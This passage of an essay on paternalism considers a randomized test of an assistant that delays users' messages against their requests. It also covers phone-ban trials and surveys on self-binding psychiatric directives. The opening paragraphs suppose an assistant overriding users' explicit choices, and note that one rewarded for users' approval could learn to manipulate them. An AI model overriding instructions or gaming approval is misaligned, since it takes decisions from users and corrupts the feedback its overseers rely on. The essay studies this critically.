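Because the groups were random, we can treat each result as an estimate for all users. About 80% would be content with a delay and about 70% without one. These percentages add up to 150%, so at least 50% of users must be content either way. That leaves at most 30%, and possibly as few as 10%, who would be content with a delay but sorry without one. Only these users meet Howard's condition that the person would approve of the decision and regret the alternative.

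The test would also show that holding suits more users than sending does. However many users would be satisfied either way, the share satisfied only by a delay would be 10 percentage points larger than the share satisfied only by prompt sending. Whether that margin justifies overriding what every one of them had asked for is a moral question that can't be settled by the survey.

Even this test would have weaknesses. People who join may be unusually willing to have an assistant look after them, and they may resent delays less because they agreed in advance that delays were possible. The researchers would also need a measure of success besides opinion, such as whether users in the comparison group tried to retract their messages the next day. And the company would have to keep users' answers out of the assistant's training, because an assistant rewarded for those answers could learn to influence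 them, as it could under a final-reward objective.

### What existing studies have done

Several published studies meet some of these conditions. In their European study, McLaughlin and colleagues interviewed patients at a fixed time and recorded how many were missing, but they asked for a single rating of the admission and had no comparison group.

A trial of classroom phone bans included a comparison group. Wharton Magazine's *Can classroom cell phone bans boost grades* describes how Alp Sungu, Pradeep Kumar Choudhury and Andreas Bjerre-Nielsen studied nearly 17,000 students at ten colleges and universities in India for a semester, randomly assigning groups of students to hand in their phones or keep them. The ban raised grades by an average of 0.086 standard deviations, according to the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *A new RCT on banning smartphones in the classroom* (2025).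 That would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 53rd percentile. Students under the ban also became substantially more supportive of phone restrictions than those who kept their phones.

Grades don't depend on what students think of the ban, so the students' approval accompanied a real, if small, benefit. They may still have approved partly because they got used to the rule. The ban helped weaker students, first-years and those outside science and engineering the most, so one could check whether support also rose most in those groups. If students who gained nothing became just as favourable, getting used to the rule would be the likelier explanation. The trial also tested a rule for whole classes, so it doesn't show how a student would react if a teacher took away only her phone after she had explained why she needed it.

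None of the studies described so far combines a randomized comparison group with separate questions about the outcome and the decision for people whose explicit choice somebody overrode.

### Approval given in advance

Some psychiatric patients can approve an override in advance through a self-binding directive, in which they instruct clinicians to treat them during a future severe episode of illness even if they refuse at the time. It is also called a Ulysses contract, after the hero who had his sailors tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas for release so that he could hear the Sirens. Such directives suit bipolar disorder particularly well because people often recover their judgment between severe episodes.

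*Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) analysed a 2017 survey sent to a British charity's mailing list. The survey asked whether it was a good idea for people to be able to have their advance care plan respected even if they no longer agreed with it when ill. Of 932 people who reported a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, 719 (77%) said yes. The researchers studied the reasons that 565 of the participants gave.

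| View of self-binding directives | Participants | Most common reason or concern |
|---|---|---|
| In favour | 463 (82%) | Illness distorts their thinking (411 people) |
| Ambivalent | 37 (7%) | Practical problems in writing or applying a directive (36 people) |
| Against | 65 (12%) | Practical problems in writing or applying a directive (33 people) |

Most supporters described a clear change in their thinking when they became ill, and wanted doctors to follow the wishes they had when well. Far fewer mentioned practical benefits such as getting treatment sooner or reducing the risk of suicide (58 people). Some saw a directive as a way to control their own lives. "It gives back the power to me," wrote one participant, who already permitted staff to detain them if necessary.

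Opponents worried that a directive could go out of date, or that they couldn't foresee what they would need. 26 of the 65 also argued that their thinking during an episode was valid, and the same number thought that overruling it would be disrespectful or violate their rights. One wrote, "Even when I'm mad, I'm still a human." Another enjoyed being manic, felt productive at those times, and expected no psychiatrist to accept this. For that person, a directive written between episodes might give one set of values power over another.

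The 82% is probably too high for everyone with the disorder. Only 5.6% of the people on the mailing list, which included carers, completed a questionnaire, and those already interested in planning ahead were more likely to do so. Most participants were white British women, and many were highly educated. The question also began by telling them that some people think self-binding is a good idea. Sugden had criticized Sunstein for a similar opening. Sunstein had told about 200 people that many people believe they have a self-control problem, then asked whether they had one, and 70% said they did.

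Sugden suggested counting how many people use tools that restrain them. His example was a British betting firm with 2.7 million online users, where gamblers were using a "panic button" to lock themselves out of about 3,000 accounts a week. By that standard, support for advance planning looks weaker. In *Why have I not been told about this?*, an earlier report on the same bipolar survey, 88% of participants wanted to plan their care in advance, but 64% had not done so. As the title suggests, many may not have known that they could, so low take-up doesn't show that they didn't want to.

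The earlier report also found more interest in self-binding among people who had experienced compulsory treatment and among those who trusted mental health services. Someone who asks doctors to override them again shows approval more convincingly than someone who only says it was right last time, because they stand to suffer if they are wrong. They may also have had several episodes, some treated early and some not, and so can compare outcomes that a patient with a single admission can only imagine.

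Unlike later thanks, a directive exists before the override, so a doctor can act on it, and the treatment it authorizes can't have produced it. It can specify which drugs to use, which hospital to avoid and what signs should prompt action. If the patient never recovers enough to thank anyone, or resents the treatment afterwards, the doctor still had permission at the time. A patient's gratitude after one episode can help them decide what to authorize before the next, but it can't give the doctor permission retroactively.

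That permission still conflicts with what the patient says during the episode. If Dougherty is right that a well-formed refusal at the time outweighs earlier consent, a directive can authorize treatment only when illness has impaired the refusal. Some theorists would apply directives even to patients who can still make decisions, but most participants in the survey seemed to assume that they would have lost that ability first. The directive still matters after that loss, even if a soft paternalist would justify treatment by the incapacity alone. Incapacity shows only that the refusal isn't decisive, and the doctor can learn from the directive whether this patient would rather risk another month of mania or spend it in hospital on a drug she hates.

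A self-binding directive needs safeguards. A patient may have written it under pressure from relatives, or changed her mind since without updating it. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities supports advance planning but wants to abolish involuntary treatment and assessments of mental capacity, which would leave doctors no accepted way to decide when the directive takes effect. Where the law does allow such directives, the patient should be able to revise or cancel hers whenever she is well. Her opinion of the last override then has a practical use, because she can refuse to authorize another if she still objects after recovering.
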